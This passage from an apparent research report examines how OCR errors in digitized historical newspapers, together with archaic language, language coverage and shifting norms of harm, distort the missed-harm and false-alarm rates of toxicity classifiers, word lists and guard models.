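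Researchers often have no figures of this kind for their own collections. *Tracking the Consumption Junction* (2019) used 18.6 million Dutch newspaper advertisements and 11.5 million articles to study how the two influenced each other. The national library supplied no suitable measure of OCR quality. The researchers knew that older issues had many more errors, so they kept to the 20th century and assumed errors were spread evenly over that period. That may have been reasonable for their purpose, but a study of how harmful language changed over time would be more affected if the assumption were wrong.

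Reading columns in the wrong order can do more damage than misreading letters. In the Europeana test, the software found 74.3 percent of the words when order was ignored. When Pletschacher and colleagues compared each page's full text in order, word accuracy was only 23.5 percent. The lower figure exaggerates the damage, because some pages have up to 20,000 words and one mistake near the start can shift everything after it. Accuracy also fell as pages got longer, and reading order tended to fail on the same long pages. A classifier that scores short passages may receive half of a crime report joined to half of an advertisement.

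Microfilm adds blur, uneven light and lost detail. The models that Vesalainen and colleagues tested did worse on black-and-white scans than on colour ones, but poor filming and worn film probably matter more than the lack of colour. When the Europeana libraries converted their scans to black and white, the share of correct words fell by just under one percentage point.

Many collections mix scans of microfilm with scans of paper. The online guide *OCR and its problems* warns that researchers could mistake the resulting difference for a historical one. If a library scanned one decade from film and the next from paper, a word might seem to become more popular only because OCR recognized it more often.

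### Black newspapers and the tests that omit them

An archive can have high error rates that nobody has measured. Beyene and Dancy reviewed work on OCR and document software from 2006 to 2025 and listed the reported training data of 13 systems. Several were trained on documents released in lawsuits against tobacco companies, mostly American business papers from the middle and late 20th century. Others used scientific articles, artificial images or web material. Black newspapers did not appear in the reported training data for any of the systems, although some developers disclosed so little that this absence is hard to confirm.

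Of the seven common text-recognition tests that Beyene and Dancy compared, only one, for Arabic, focused on historical documents, and none deliberately included Black newspapers. Only three of the 13 recognition systems had published figures for historical scans. One of these, olmOCR 2, passed 82.3 percent of the checks on old mathematical texts but only 47.7 percent on other old scans. The Library of Congress's online collection has 344 African American newspapers that would be suitable for such tests.

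Beyene and Dancy ran three systems on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837, to see what such tests might miss. Tesseract mistook the lines between columns for text and read straight across the page, so poetry ran into civic reports. Surya, a newer system that first analyses the layout, got stuck repeating characters. olmOCR 2 replaced some of the printed names with more likely words.

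Beyene and Dancy used one page without ground truth, which cannot give an error rate. They also did not run the systems on a white-owned newspaper from the same year, which might have produced the same mistakes. Their study therefore shows a gap in testing, but not that OCR reads Black newspapers worse than others of the same age.

Recognition errors may concentrate in some Black newspapers and magazines. Black publishers faced poverty and political persecution, which affected how their papers were produced and which copies survived. *The North Star*, an abolitionist weekly, printed seven columns of tiny type on a page, and the surviving scans are blurred and crooked. *Mirror of Liberty*, a magazine from about a decade earlier, had two wide columns and larger type, so not all of the Black press is equally difficult. These papers covered slavery and racist violence, so they contain many passages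 that a safety classifier could wrongly flag or miss.

### The page, the training data and the date of processing

These differences come from the condition and layout of the page, the OCR model's training data, and the date when a library processed the scan. These causes often occur together. For example, a blackletter newspaper on worn microfilm may also have been processed by an early engine trained on very little blackletter. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

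The American figures come close to isolating the effect of the page itself on errors, because the same software processed pages from every decade. Part of the drop in errors could still be due to the software having been trained on more type from later years.

*CHURRO* isolates the effect of training data more cleanly. It compares the small Qwen model's scores on the same test pages before and after further training on about 97,000 historical pages. The score rose from 30.3 to 63.2 percent for printed Finnish and from 37.1 to 74.1 percent for printed Japanese. Spanish, which the model already read well, gained only four points. Training therefore removed nearly half of the model's original shortfall in Finnish without better scans. Printed Chinese rose only from 0.5 to 6.2 percent, but the training set had just six pages of it.

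The Finnish newspaper *Uusi Suometar* shows how the date of processing can affect recognition quality. The National Library of Finland digitized its issues from 1869 to 1918, about 86,000 pages, and later ran text recognition on them again. The share of recognized words rose from 68.2 to about 83 percent (Kettunen, Keskustalo and colleagues, 2022, *Optical character recognition quality affects perceived usefulness of historical newspaper clippings*). Because the newspaper and its spelling were the same both times, the entire gain came from the new processing.

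The first run used ABBYY FineReader and the second used Tesseract. In the Europeana test, though, FineReader got 75.3 percent of words correct and Tesseract only 53.8 percent. Versions and settings differ, so a program's name is a poor guide to the quality of its text. The Europeana project used FineReader 11, whereas versions 7 and 8 produced most of the Finnish library's text, according to *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025).

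Newer OCR programs usually have better training data, so the processing date partly reflects differences in training data. The date still matters separately because old OCR text stays in a collection until someone replaces it, and better software doesn't help a model that trains on the old files. Also, if a library processed a newspaper's issues up to 1899 in one year and the rest ten years later, the measured rate of harmful content could jump in 1900 for no historical reason.

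Comparing several systems on the same pages can help identify the cause of errors. Every system failed on the printed Chinese newspapers, which suggests that the layout was at least part of the problem. On printed Bangla, Gemini scored 94.5 percent and Azure OCR 15.3 percent, so the pages were readable and the problem was Azure's software.

Without such a comparison, the causes are easy to confuse. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) counted sentences free of OCR errors in books from HathiTrust, a digital library that many universities share. Books that Google had digitized were generally cleaner than those from the Internet Archive. Harvard's books were an exception, but they were also much older on average than the rest, and the researchers attributed the difference to age.

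## How a misread letter becomes a missed harm or a false alarm

A misreading affects a safety classifier only if it changes something the classifier uses. A word list uses single words. A trained model may use a word, the pieces that software splits it into, or the sentence around it. Some of these changes hide harmful text, while others make harmless text look harmful.

### Broken keywords

A word list finds an insult only if every letter is right. Suppose OCR misreads each character with probability c, and one misreading makes no other more likely. The chance that a word of n letters survives is then

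P(survival) = (1 − c)ⁿ

The table uses the CER as an estimate of c, which is slightly too high because the CER also counts inserted characters.

| Letters in the word | Survival at 2% CER | At 10% CER | At 20% CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 66% | 41% |
| 6 | 89% | 53% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 11% |

At a CER of 10 percent, a list would miss almost half of all six-letter insults and about two thirds of ten-letter ones.

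Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, searched seven American newspapers from 1850 to 1865 for "slave" and "servant", but the OCR text also contained forms such as "slove", "ser vant" and "slaveto". A search for the exact word misses these forms, as it would with a misread slur. They used a model that compares words by their letter sequences to list likely misreadings, and two people decided which to accept. The accepted forms added 14,241 passages for "slave" and 5,765 for "servant".

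Other passages were probably still missed, because Park and Cordell rejected fragments such as "sla", which could also come from "slate" or "slam". Even people found the choice difficult. In the first round, the two readers' agreement on "servant" was only 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why misreadings are not independent

Misreadings are concentrated on bad pages. When Dell Research Harvard ran text recognition on newspapers from one day in each decade, it found non-words more than three times as often in the blocks its image model had classed as illegible as in the legible ones. The amount of suspicious text also varies between whole books. In the Polish corpus *Wieszcz-XIX*, the median document had 1.6 percent suspicious-looking words, such as those with a digit attached to a letter, while the worst had 20.9 percent.

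Because of this clustering, the formula underestimates the average chance that a word is read correctly. Suppose one page has no errors and another has a CER of 20 percent. At their mean CER of 10 percent, the formula gives a six-letter word a 53 percent chance of being read correctly. The true average is 63 percent, halfway between 100 percent on the first page and 26 percent on the second. But all the misread words are on the second page, so a newspaper with many such pages will seem to contain fewer insults than it printed.

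Repetition also protects less when errors cluster. If an article uses a six-letter insult three times and the CER is 10 percent, the formula gives only a 10 percent chance that OCR misreads all three (0.47³). But if the whole article sits in a dark corner of the scan, all three may be unreadable.

Errors also cluster within words. If words averaged five characters, the CERs of Qwen and TrOCR on 18th-century English print would imply word error rates of 3.0 and 5.1 percent. Vesalainen and colleagues measured 2.5 and 3.9 percent, so damaged words probably tend to have more than one wrong letter. Line length made a bigger difference. Qwen's word error rate was 9.2 percent on short lines and 2.3 percent on long ones, and TrOCR's was 15.3 and 3.6 percent. An insult in a headline may therefore be more likely to be misread than the same insult in the middle of a paragraph.

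The formula also assumes that OCR replaces one letter at a time. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) notes that about 80 percent of human spelling mistakes are a single edit away from the intended word, whereas OCR errors often involve several characters, such as "ri" becoming "n" or "m" becoming "iii". OCR can also split a word without misreading any letter. In the historical books studied in *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021), 54 percent of errors were words split by a false space, 43 percent were misread words, and 3 percent were words run together. A six-letter insult has five places where a false space can hide it from a word list.

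Finally, an engine may get one letter wrong every time. Every word with that letter then disappears, however low the overall CER is.

### The long s and the false obscenity

The long s is the best-known example. Printers used it at the start and in the middle of words, and an ordinary s at the end. The long s looks like an f without the full crossbar, and early OCR usually read it as an f.

In December 2010 Google released the Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in its scanned books. LibraryThing's blog post *Romeo and Juliet, with—Get your mind out the gutter!* (2010), published the same day, pointed out that the f-word seemed more popular in 1725 than in modern times. The word in the books was actually "suck", or "suck'd" in Shakespeare. Liberman's *More on "culturomics"* quotes the blogger Giles Thomas, who noticed that the f-word seemed very popular from 1750 to 1820 and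 then seemed to vanish for 140 years. Thomas checked the uses from 1750 to 1755 and found that every one was clearly meant to be "suck".

Misreading the long s as "f" usually produces a non-word, such as "beft" for "best", or a harmless real word, such as "funk" for "sunk". But C4's filter removes any document containing a listed word, so one "suck" misread this way would be enough to discard a whole 18th-century book. The same error can also hide harm, because it turns "savage" into "favage" and "slave" into "flave". A word list could flag an old travel book for an obscenity its author never wrote and miss its description of people as savages.

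Google acknowledges that the OCR for its 2009 data often read the long s as an f in English from before the 19th century, so "best" became "beft". Orwant (2012), in *Ngram Viewer 2.0*, announced new data with better OCR, and Google has since released further improved versions. The 2012 fix may have been incomplete, since Ordan (2013), in *Google Ngrams tool?* on a linguists' mailing list, agreed with a colleague who still saw a peak for the f-word in the early 19th century and blamed the long s.

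Corrections can also go too far. In 2010, a commenter on Liberman's post reported that text copied from Google Books handled the long s almost perfectly, but sometimes had an s where the page had a real f. Such an error could turn an obscenity into "suck".

Google had excluded books with low OCR quality from the Ngram data, but false obscenities remained because OCR can consistently misread one letter in a book while getting nearly everything else right. The 2009 data is still available so that researchers can repeat older studies, and a word list run on it will flag the same false obscenities.

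### Words split into unfamiliar tokens

A trained classifier does not need an exact match, but it has a related weakness. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model has learned a list of numbers for each token that represents how the token is used. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rare words into several.

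A misspelling can turn a common word into a rare string. The tokenizer of Llama 3.2 treats "doctor" as one token but cuts "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a Turkish example in which a space moves by one letter, so that "gün sayısı" ("day count") becomes "güns ayısı". The same tokenizer cuts this into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". If OCR breaks an insult in this way, the classifier receives pieces that it may never have seen in hateful text. It can still infer the meaning from the surrounding words, but only if OCR has read enough of them correctly.

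Splitting also increases the number of tokens, and many small classifiers accept only a limited number, such as 512 for BERT, a widely used text model. A passage of 450 tokens fits, but if noise lengthens it by 30 percent to 585, the last 73 tokens are cut off, along with any threat they contain, unless the developer divides the passage.

### Recent experiments with noisy text

Altıntaş and colleagues, who first released TokSuite in December 2025, tested how much the choice of tokenizer matters. They trained 14 language models that had the same design, starting point and mix of training data but different tokenizers. The models then answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as naming the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question with typing mistakes, missing spaces, imitation OCR errors and other changes.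 The researchers measured the share of accuracy that each model lost:

relative drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text

Noise caused an average relative drop of 0.15 in English (for example, from 80 to 68 percent) and 0.21 in the other languages. This comparison is rough because the languages did not all receive the same kinds of noise. Simulated OCR errors alone caused an average drop of 0.16 in English and 0.24 in Chinese. The drop in Chinese ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the tokenizer.

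Models whose tokenizers keep whole words together tended to have larger performance drops, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar token. ByT5 avoids this problem by processing text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. Its drop on Chinese OCR errors was 0.11, one of the smallest, but its drop in English was 0.18, slightly worse than average.

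*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) compared BERT with PIXEL, a model with no tokenizer. PIXEL draws the text as an image and processes it in small patches. Because it works from that text rather than the original scan, a misread letter stays misread, but it changes only a small part of the image.

The researchers trained both models on clean text to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They then added simulated typing mistakes at rates of up to 40 percent.

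| At the 40% typo rate | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Change in input length, film reviews | +29.8% | about −1% |
| Change in input length, sentence pairs | +29.1% | about −1% |
| Share of clean accuracy lost, film reviews | 20.4% | 3.5% |
| Share of clean accuracy lost, sentence pairs | 23.7% | 7.2% |

PIXEL is less accurate than BERT on clean English, scoring 85.9 against 92.3 percent on film reviews in another of the paper's experiments, and some of its training runs failed completely. BERT could still be the better choice for lightly damaged text. PIXEL might handle OCR errors especially well, since OCR tends to confuse letters that look alike, but Tang and colleagues tested only typing mistakes.

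Neither study measured safety labels, and both used artificial noise. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) used real OCR text from 18th-century books, though it tested how well models find Latin, which is a different task from finding hatred. Text-only models scored more than 14 points lower on the raw OCR than on a version that another AI model had corrected. They also scored lower than the best model that worked from the page image.

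How much misspellings hurt a classifier depends on the task. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, review evidence that misspellings reduce accuracy in text classification and translation. They also mention earlier studies in which misspellings seemed to matter little for sorting well-edited documents by topic. A likely reason is that an article about farming has dozens of words that reveal its topic, so it can still be sorted correctly when several are misspelled. An openly racist editorial may have just as many signs of harm, but a news report with one slur has far fewer. Average results on general tasks could therefore understate the damage to safety labels that depend on a few words.

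### Lost context

Even if OCR reads a slur correctly, it may damage the words that show how the writer used it. An abolitionist newspaper might print, "It is false that these people are brutes". If OCR loses the first four words, only the insult remains. Losing a few words could move a passage from one end to the other of the 0 to 3 scale that Arnett and colleagues gave to Llama.

Quotation marks are also easy to lose because they are small. Without them, a speech that an editor quoted to attack it can look like the editor's own opinion. Misreading "not" as "now" can have a similar effect.

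The rest of an article's vocabulary may not make up for a misread word. Park and Cordell compared the words that appeared near "slave" in four Southern newspapers, which they treated as pro-slavery, and three Northern antislavery ones. Both groups mostly used legal, political and economic terms near "slave". Their vocabulary differed more around "servant", with domestic words in the South and religious ones in the North. They did not test a classifier, but their result suggests that the topic words around "slave" are weak evidence of whether a writer defended slavery or condemned it. That often depends on a few words of approval, denial or attribution.

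Layout errors remove context on a larger scale. The Library of Congress text that Park and Cordell used has no breaks between articles and often puts the ends of sentences in the wrong place, so they kept only the lines just before and after each keyword. A classifier that scores short passages from the same text could likewise lose context, and mark a quotation as hateful because the sentence condemning it is in another passage. If the software has mixed two columns, a slur may appear in the middle of a grocery advertisement, and the classifier may miss real abuse because most of the passage is harmless.

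### Garbled text that scores high

A classifier gives every text a score, even one that is unlike anything in its training data. It usually has no way to report that a passage is unreadable. A simple method called naive Bayes shows how such a passage can get a high score. It adds up evidence from each word w:

log-odds of harm = log(h / (1 − h)) + Σ log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

Here h is the share of harmful texts in the training data. The second part compares how common each word is in harmful and harmless training texts. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a score of 0.5, and negative log-odds to a lower score. If the method ignores unknown words, as it often does, those words don't change the log-odds.

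Suppose a developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so that the first part is 0. A harmless passage has 20 ordinary words, each of which adds −0.2, for a total of −4 and a score of 0.02. If OCR turns 18 of the words into unknown strings, which add nothing, the total is only −0.4 and the score rises to 0.40. Nothing in the passage suggests harm, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 would mark it as harmful because the OCR errors removed most of the evidence that it was harmless.

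The same noise would hide harm instead if harmful texts were rarer in the training data. If they made up only 5 percent of it, the calculation would start at −2.9, and the garbled passage would score 0.03. A hateful passage with most of its words destroyed would also score close to 0.05. The share of harmful texts in the training data therefore partly determines whether the classifier treats unreadable text as harmful or harmless.

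Larger models do not add up words in this way, but accidental patterns can still affect their scores, as capital letters did in the web classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried. OCR noise can add capitals, and *Wieszcz-XIX* counts a capital after a lowercase letter within a word as a sign of misreading. Noise might therefore raise such a classifier's scores. The general experiments do not show how often this happens, because they counted wrong answers without recording whether harm scores rose or fell.

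### How the errors combine

Missed harms and false alarms can distort a comparison in opposite directions. In an example with invented numbers, a clean stratum and a noisy one each have 1,000 articles, of which 50 are harmful. Noise lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 50 percent and raises its false positive rate from 2 to 8 percent.

| | Clean stratum | Noisy stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful articles | 50 | 50 |
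| Harmful articles marked | 40 | 25 |
| Harmful articles missed | 10 | 25 |
| Harmless articles marked | 19 | 76 |
| All marked articles | 59 (5.9%) | 101 (10.1%) |
| Share of marked articles that are harmless | 32% | 75% |

The classifier flags articles 1.7 times as often in the noisy stratum as in the clean one, although both contain the same share of harmful articles. It also misses more of the harmful articles in the noisy stratum, and about three quarters of the articles it flags there are harmless.

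The result follows from the formula for the share of texts that a classifier marks:

marked share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Here p is the true share of harmful texts. Because p is 5 percent, the loss of 30 points of sensitivity lowers the marked share by only 1.5 points (0.05 × 30). The 6-point increase in the false positive rate applies to the other 95 percent of texts and raises the marked share by 5.7 points. In this example, an increase in the false positive rate from 2 to about 3.6 percent would be enough to cancel out the loss of sensitivity, and any larger increase would make the noisy stratum look more harmful than the clean one.

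A researcher who knew both error rates for each stratum could calculate the true 5 percent. But a developer who deleted every marked article would remove more text from the noisy stratum and still leave it with a higher share of harmful articles. The deletions would include 8 percent of the harmless articles in the noisy stratum and 2 percent of those in the clean one. Of the 899 articles left in the noisy stratum, 25 (2.8 percent) would be harmful, compared with 10 of 941 (1.1 percent) in the clean one.

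## Telling recognition noise apart from old language, other languages and changed norms

Safety classifiers often do badly on digitized historical text. This text is full of OCR errors, but it also differs from the classifiers' training data in other ways that could explain the failures. The wording is archaic, the language may be rare in the training data, and the people judging the text may have a different idea of harm from the classifier's developers. A library that pays for better OCR may therefore not see the classifier improve.

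These causes tend to occur together. An Arabic newspaper from 1890 is old, not in English, and hard for OCR to read. *Detoxifying the Commons*, a blog post about cleaning the cultural heritage texts in Common Corpus, gives both the variety of languages and the age of the texts as reasons existing classifiers work very poorly on them.

The evidence cited for the effect of OCR errors can also be weaker than it sounds. Arnett and colleagues write that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate, citing *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023). That study trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, on Caribbean newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. The researchers then tested 110 common misspellings. The correct word was among a misspelling's five nearest neighbours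 in 64 percent of cases when the software kept words whole, and in 37 percent when it split words into pieces. Misspellings can therefore make it harder for a model to represent a word's meaning correctly, but the study used no toxicity classifier and this experiment had no harm labels, so it cannot show how many harmful texts a classifier would miss.

*Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* identified the combined effect of language change and OCR quality as a topic for future research.

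### Failures on clean text

Classifiers can do poorly on old texts even without OCR errors, which suggests that these errors are not the main cause. *Responsible AI and the Middle Ages* (Demelas, 2026) tested the multilingual version of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on the 2,605 sentences of Joseph Bédier's modern French translation of the *Chanson de Roland*, a medieval French epic about Charlemagne's war against Muslims in Spain. Detoxify flagged some explicit threats and insults but missed what Demelas considers the most problematic content, including religious misrepresentation, stories of forced conversion and anti-Black racism.

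OCR noise is an unlikely explanation, because the translation is modern print and Demelas's abstract mentions no misreadings. The translation into modern French also removes most of the archaic wording. The text being in French could still have contributed. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that Detoxify's developers trained it on online comments they had put through Google Translate. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says French toxicity detection is underdeveloped because it lacks large French datasets with human labels.

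The other likely cause is how harm is defined. One famous line of the poem declares that pagans are wrong and Christians are right. It contains no insult, and a line like it would not stand out in a set of rude comments. Running Detoxify on an English translation of the same lines would help separate the two causes. If it still missed the forced conversions, poor handling of French could not be the main reason.

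Demelas's result shows that a classifier can miss prejudice in clean text, but not how often. The journal's proofing site has only the abstract, which gives no counts or threshold. Demelas also argues that the field lacks human-labelled historical texts, and without such labels nobody can calculate a classifier's sensitivity.

Clean text can cause false alarms too. Arnett and colleagues printed some of the Common Corpus passages that scored highest on the modern web classifier they tried. One, with a score of 0.99, was a clean Bible passage that says what the Israelites may eat and tells them to set aside a tenth of their corn, wine and oil. Arnett and colleagues suggest that archaic language such as "dieth" and "thy" may explain the score, because it was rare in the classifier's training data. They did not test this, and a word like "alien" might have raised the score instead. Scoring a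 modern translation of the same verses would be an easy check.

Another passage, about an 18th-century French church bell, scored 0.97. Several of its words are garbled, but OCR noise is only one possible cause of the false alarm. The passage is in French, and the classifier was built for English. Most of it is in capitals, which tended to raise this classifier's scores and probably come from the inscription rather than from OCR. It also has old spellings, such as "NOVS" for "nous".

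Some of the garbling may come from encoding errors rather than misread letters. The name Bellière appears as "BELLIÃ^RE", which is typical of text saved in one character encoding and opened in another. To isolate the effect of noise, someone would have to repair the garbled characters, leave the rest unchanged, and score the passage again.

These passages come from the top of the score range, so they show what kinds of false alarm occur, but not how common they are or what harm the classifier missed.

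Better OCR can increase false alarms. In the newspapers where a listed insult always meant a female dog or other animal, the word list matched it only where OCR had read it correctly, so cleaner text would produce more of these false matches.

Borenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with old usage. They used keywords to label the gender and race of people mentioned in their newspapers, and checked 56 of them by hand. About 80 percent had the right labels for both, but many of those wrongly labelled female seemed to be ships, which writers of the time called "she".

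### Languages the classifier knows poorly

Classifiers can perform very differently across languages even on clean modern text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, using short sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked.

The 138 to 145 hateful sentences per language contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless sentences resemble hate in their wording, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Both sets are deliberately hard, so the error rates below are probably higher than on ordinary text.

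The table shows three of the systems. The word list covers more than 50 languages and is largely translated from an Italian list. Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot is unsafe. Hate speech detection is therefore not quite the task they were built for.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
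|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 62.9% | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| French | 21.1% | 73.6% | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

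Qwen3Guard-8B missed 9 percent of the hateful English text and 63 percent of the hateful Arabic text, with no OCR involved. OCR also tends to make more errors on Arabic than on English, so a researcher who found the same gap between scanned English and Arabic newspapers could easily blame the scans for a difference that also appears in text that was never scanned.

The gap between English and French was only 3.5 points, which could be chance with so few sentences. Language may therefore matter less for most of Common Corpus's old print, at least with a recent guard model. It mattered more for an older type of toxicity classifier in the same test, whose typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, a harmless Portuguese newspaper would look far more toxic than a harmless French one.

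A low false positive rate can mean that a system cannot read the text. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test sentences were in Latin letters. OCR software that outputs the wrong script would have the same effect. Script can also raise scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose multilingual training data was designed to remove a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raised the unsafe score.

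Larger models do not necessarily close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one; guessing would give 50 percent. From the small Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average across nine of the languages rose from 65 to 81 percent, but Arabic rose only from 55 to 59 percent and Hindi stayed at 54. The sentences were clear enough to native speakers, who individually judged the Arabic ones with 86 percent accuracy and the Hindi ones with 92 percent, averaged over hateful and harmless cases.

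Some gap in measured error rates between the best and worst languages will always appear by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10 percent and each had 100 test sentences, the expected gap would be 9.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance in this test, so most of the gap is probably real.

All three researchers run or advise a company that sells harm detection software, which gives them an interest in showing that existing systems rely too much on wording. But they used public sentences and open models and released their code, so others can check the figures.

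*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a smaller gap, with safeguards in other languages tending to lag only slightly behind English. It examined the answers that language models gave to users, with human judgements taking precedence. The two results do not contradict each other, because a model can refuse a harmful request in a language without being good at judging newspaper articles in it.

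### What counts as harmful in an 1850 newspaper

A classifier's harm label for an old article may differ from a historian's judgment even when every word is legible and the classifier can process the language.

Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, defines toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, argues that the industry has constructed the category of toxicity by contrast with speech it considers civil, healthy and rational. A courteous essay from 1850 that defended slavery on economic grounds might pass as civil, and a classifier that let it through would be applying its definition correctly.

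The same definition can also give high scores to text that opposes prejudice. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, ran Perspective on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, of which about 19 percent expressed or discussed antisemitism. On four of five measures, posts criticizing antisemitism had higher median scores than posts affirming it. In one pair of sentences on a similar topic, the critical one scored above 0.9 for identity attack, while the antisemitic one scored below 0.2 on every measure.

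The comparison across all posts is not entirely fair, because most critical posts came from Twitter and most antisemitic ones from Telegram. Many critical posts also mentioned Nazis or the Holocaust, which may have raised their scores. An abolitionist newspaper would have a similar problem, because condemning slavery usually requires describing it.

A label for an 1850 text must therefore depend on what the writer is doing. A report of a massacre describes violence without supporting it. One editor may quote a slaveholder's speech to attack it, and another may print it with approval. Arnett and colleagues' 0 to 3 scale covers these cases in principle, since an objective mention scores 0.

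The examples from Arnett and colleagues show how hard the scale is to apply. In one newspaper text, a witness describes events that ended with a child lying in a yard. The researchers gave it a violence score of 1, although they wrote that it was not toxic and did not promote violence, which should make it a 0 under the scale's wording.

Another text, from about 1889, predicts that the Black politician John Mercer Langston will not get a seat in Congress, and uses a slur while mocking how the government treated Black officials. It received the top score for racial bias. The stated reason was that it "discusses systems" that would keep Langston out because of his race. Another reader could see this as mere description and score it lower, or find the mockery itself hateful. The annotators deliberately ignored offensive words, so the slur did not affect the score.

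Whether a once-neutral word should count as hostile depends on why the text is being classified. The US census of 1850 had a column for people who were "deaf and dumb, blind, insane, idiotic, pauper, or convict". "Idiotic" was an official term, so a historian measuring hostility in 1850 would not count it. A developer screening training data might, because a model trained on the text could learn to use the word today. *Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting outdated terms in heritage collections and explaining them instead of removing them. This can suit catalogue entries that use such words without malice.

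These choices affect a classifier's measured error rates. If the labels follow today's norms and the classifier looks only for open abuse, its sensitivity will seem low even on clean text. Wrong labels have the same effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English test set labelled much harmless content as unsafe, which made the model appear to miss more harm than it did.

Even native speakers from the same period can disagree about what is hateful. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, individual French annotators labelled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless French sentences as hateful.

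### Where noise is the likely cause

*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a search for racial covenants (clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home) in the property deeds of Santa Clara County, California. The deeds are all of one type, and what counts as a covenant is fairly clear, so old language, other languages and changed norms explain little of the classification error.

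A keyword search found 97.1 percent of the pages with covenants, but missed some because OCR had misspelled the racial terms. It also wrongly flagged 28.9 percent of the pages without covenants, partly because a misspelled word could contain a racial term by chance. A pattern search that allowed for misspellings reduced this false positive rate to 2.2 percent.

The improvement suggests that OCR errors caused many of the false alarms. Confirming this would require running the original keyword search on correct transcriptions of the same deeds. The results may not carry over to newspapers, where hateful passages have no standard legal wording and may contain only one telling word.

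Recall figures can leave out harmful text that OCR errors have hidden. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (2025) compares a new method for detecting racial covenants in deeds with an older one that tolerates some misspellings. Volunteers had read only the deeds that the older method flagged, so the researchers had to assume that it had found every covenant, though they acknowledge that OCR errors caused it to miss an "unknown number". The new method's recall of 88.9 percent of documents is therefore measured only against covenants that the older method found. Neither method's recall accounts for the covenants that OCR errors hid from the older method.

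Bell and colleagues separated transcription errors from classifier errors in speech, using 1,954 English and Spanish audio samples with automatic transcripts. Three people per language listened to the audio, decided whether it was toxic, and noted whether it mentioned a group such as women or Muslims. They also corrected the transcripts, 21 percent of which had errors. The researchers then ran a word list, Detoxify and another text classifier on both the automatic and the corrected transcripts.

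Correcting the transcripts slightly improved overall performance but had little or no effect on the false positive rate for samples that mentioned a group. Since the audio and labels stayed the same, transcription errors could not explain most of those false positives. Bell and colleagues conclude that better classifiers would reduce this bias more than better transcription would.

Historical OCR could give a different result. Almost four fifths of the speech transcripts were already correct, so there was little noise to remove, but a page of old newspaper may have errors in every paragraph. The finding about group mentions also concerns false alarms, and noise might have a larger effect on missed harm.

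### A test that would separate the causes

The same design would work for print. It needs pages that exist both as OCR text and as keyed text, which people have typed or corrected. Other people would read the page images and label each passage as harmful or harmless. A classifier would then score both versions of every passage.

The labels have to come from the image because OCR may have lost the harmful words, as the covenant project shows. The image also preserves quotation marks and column breaks, which can show whether a writer endorsed a statement or reported it.

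Suppose one stratum has 200 harmful passages and the classifier gives these invented results.

| | Caught in OCR text | Missed in OCR text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in keyed text | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Missed in keyed text | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

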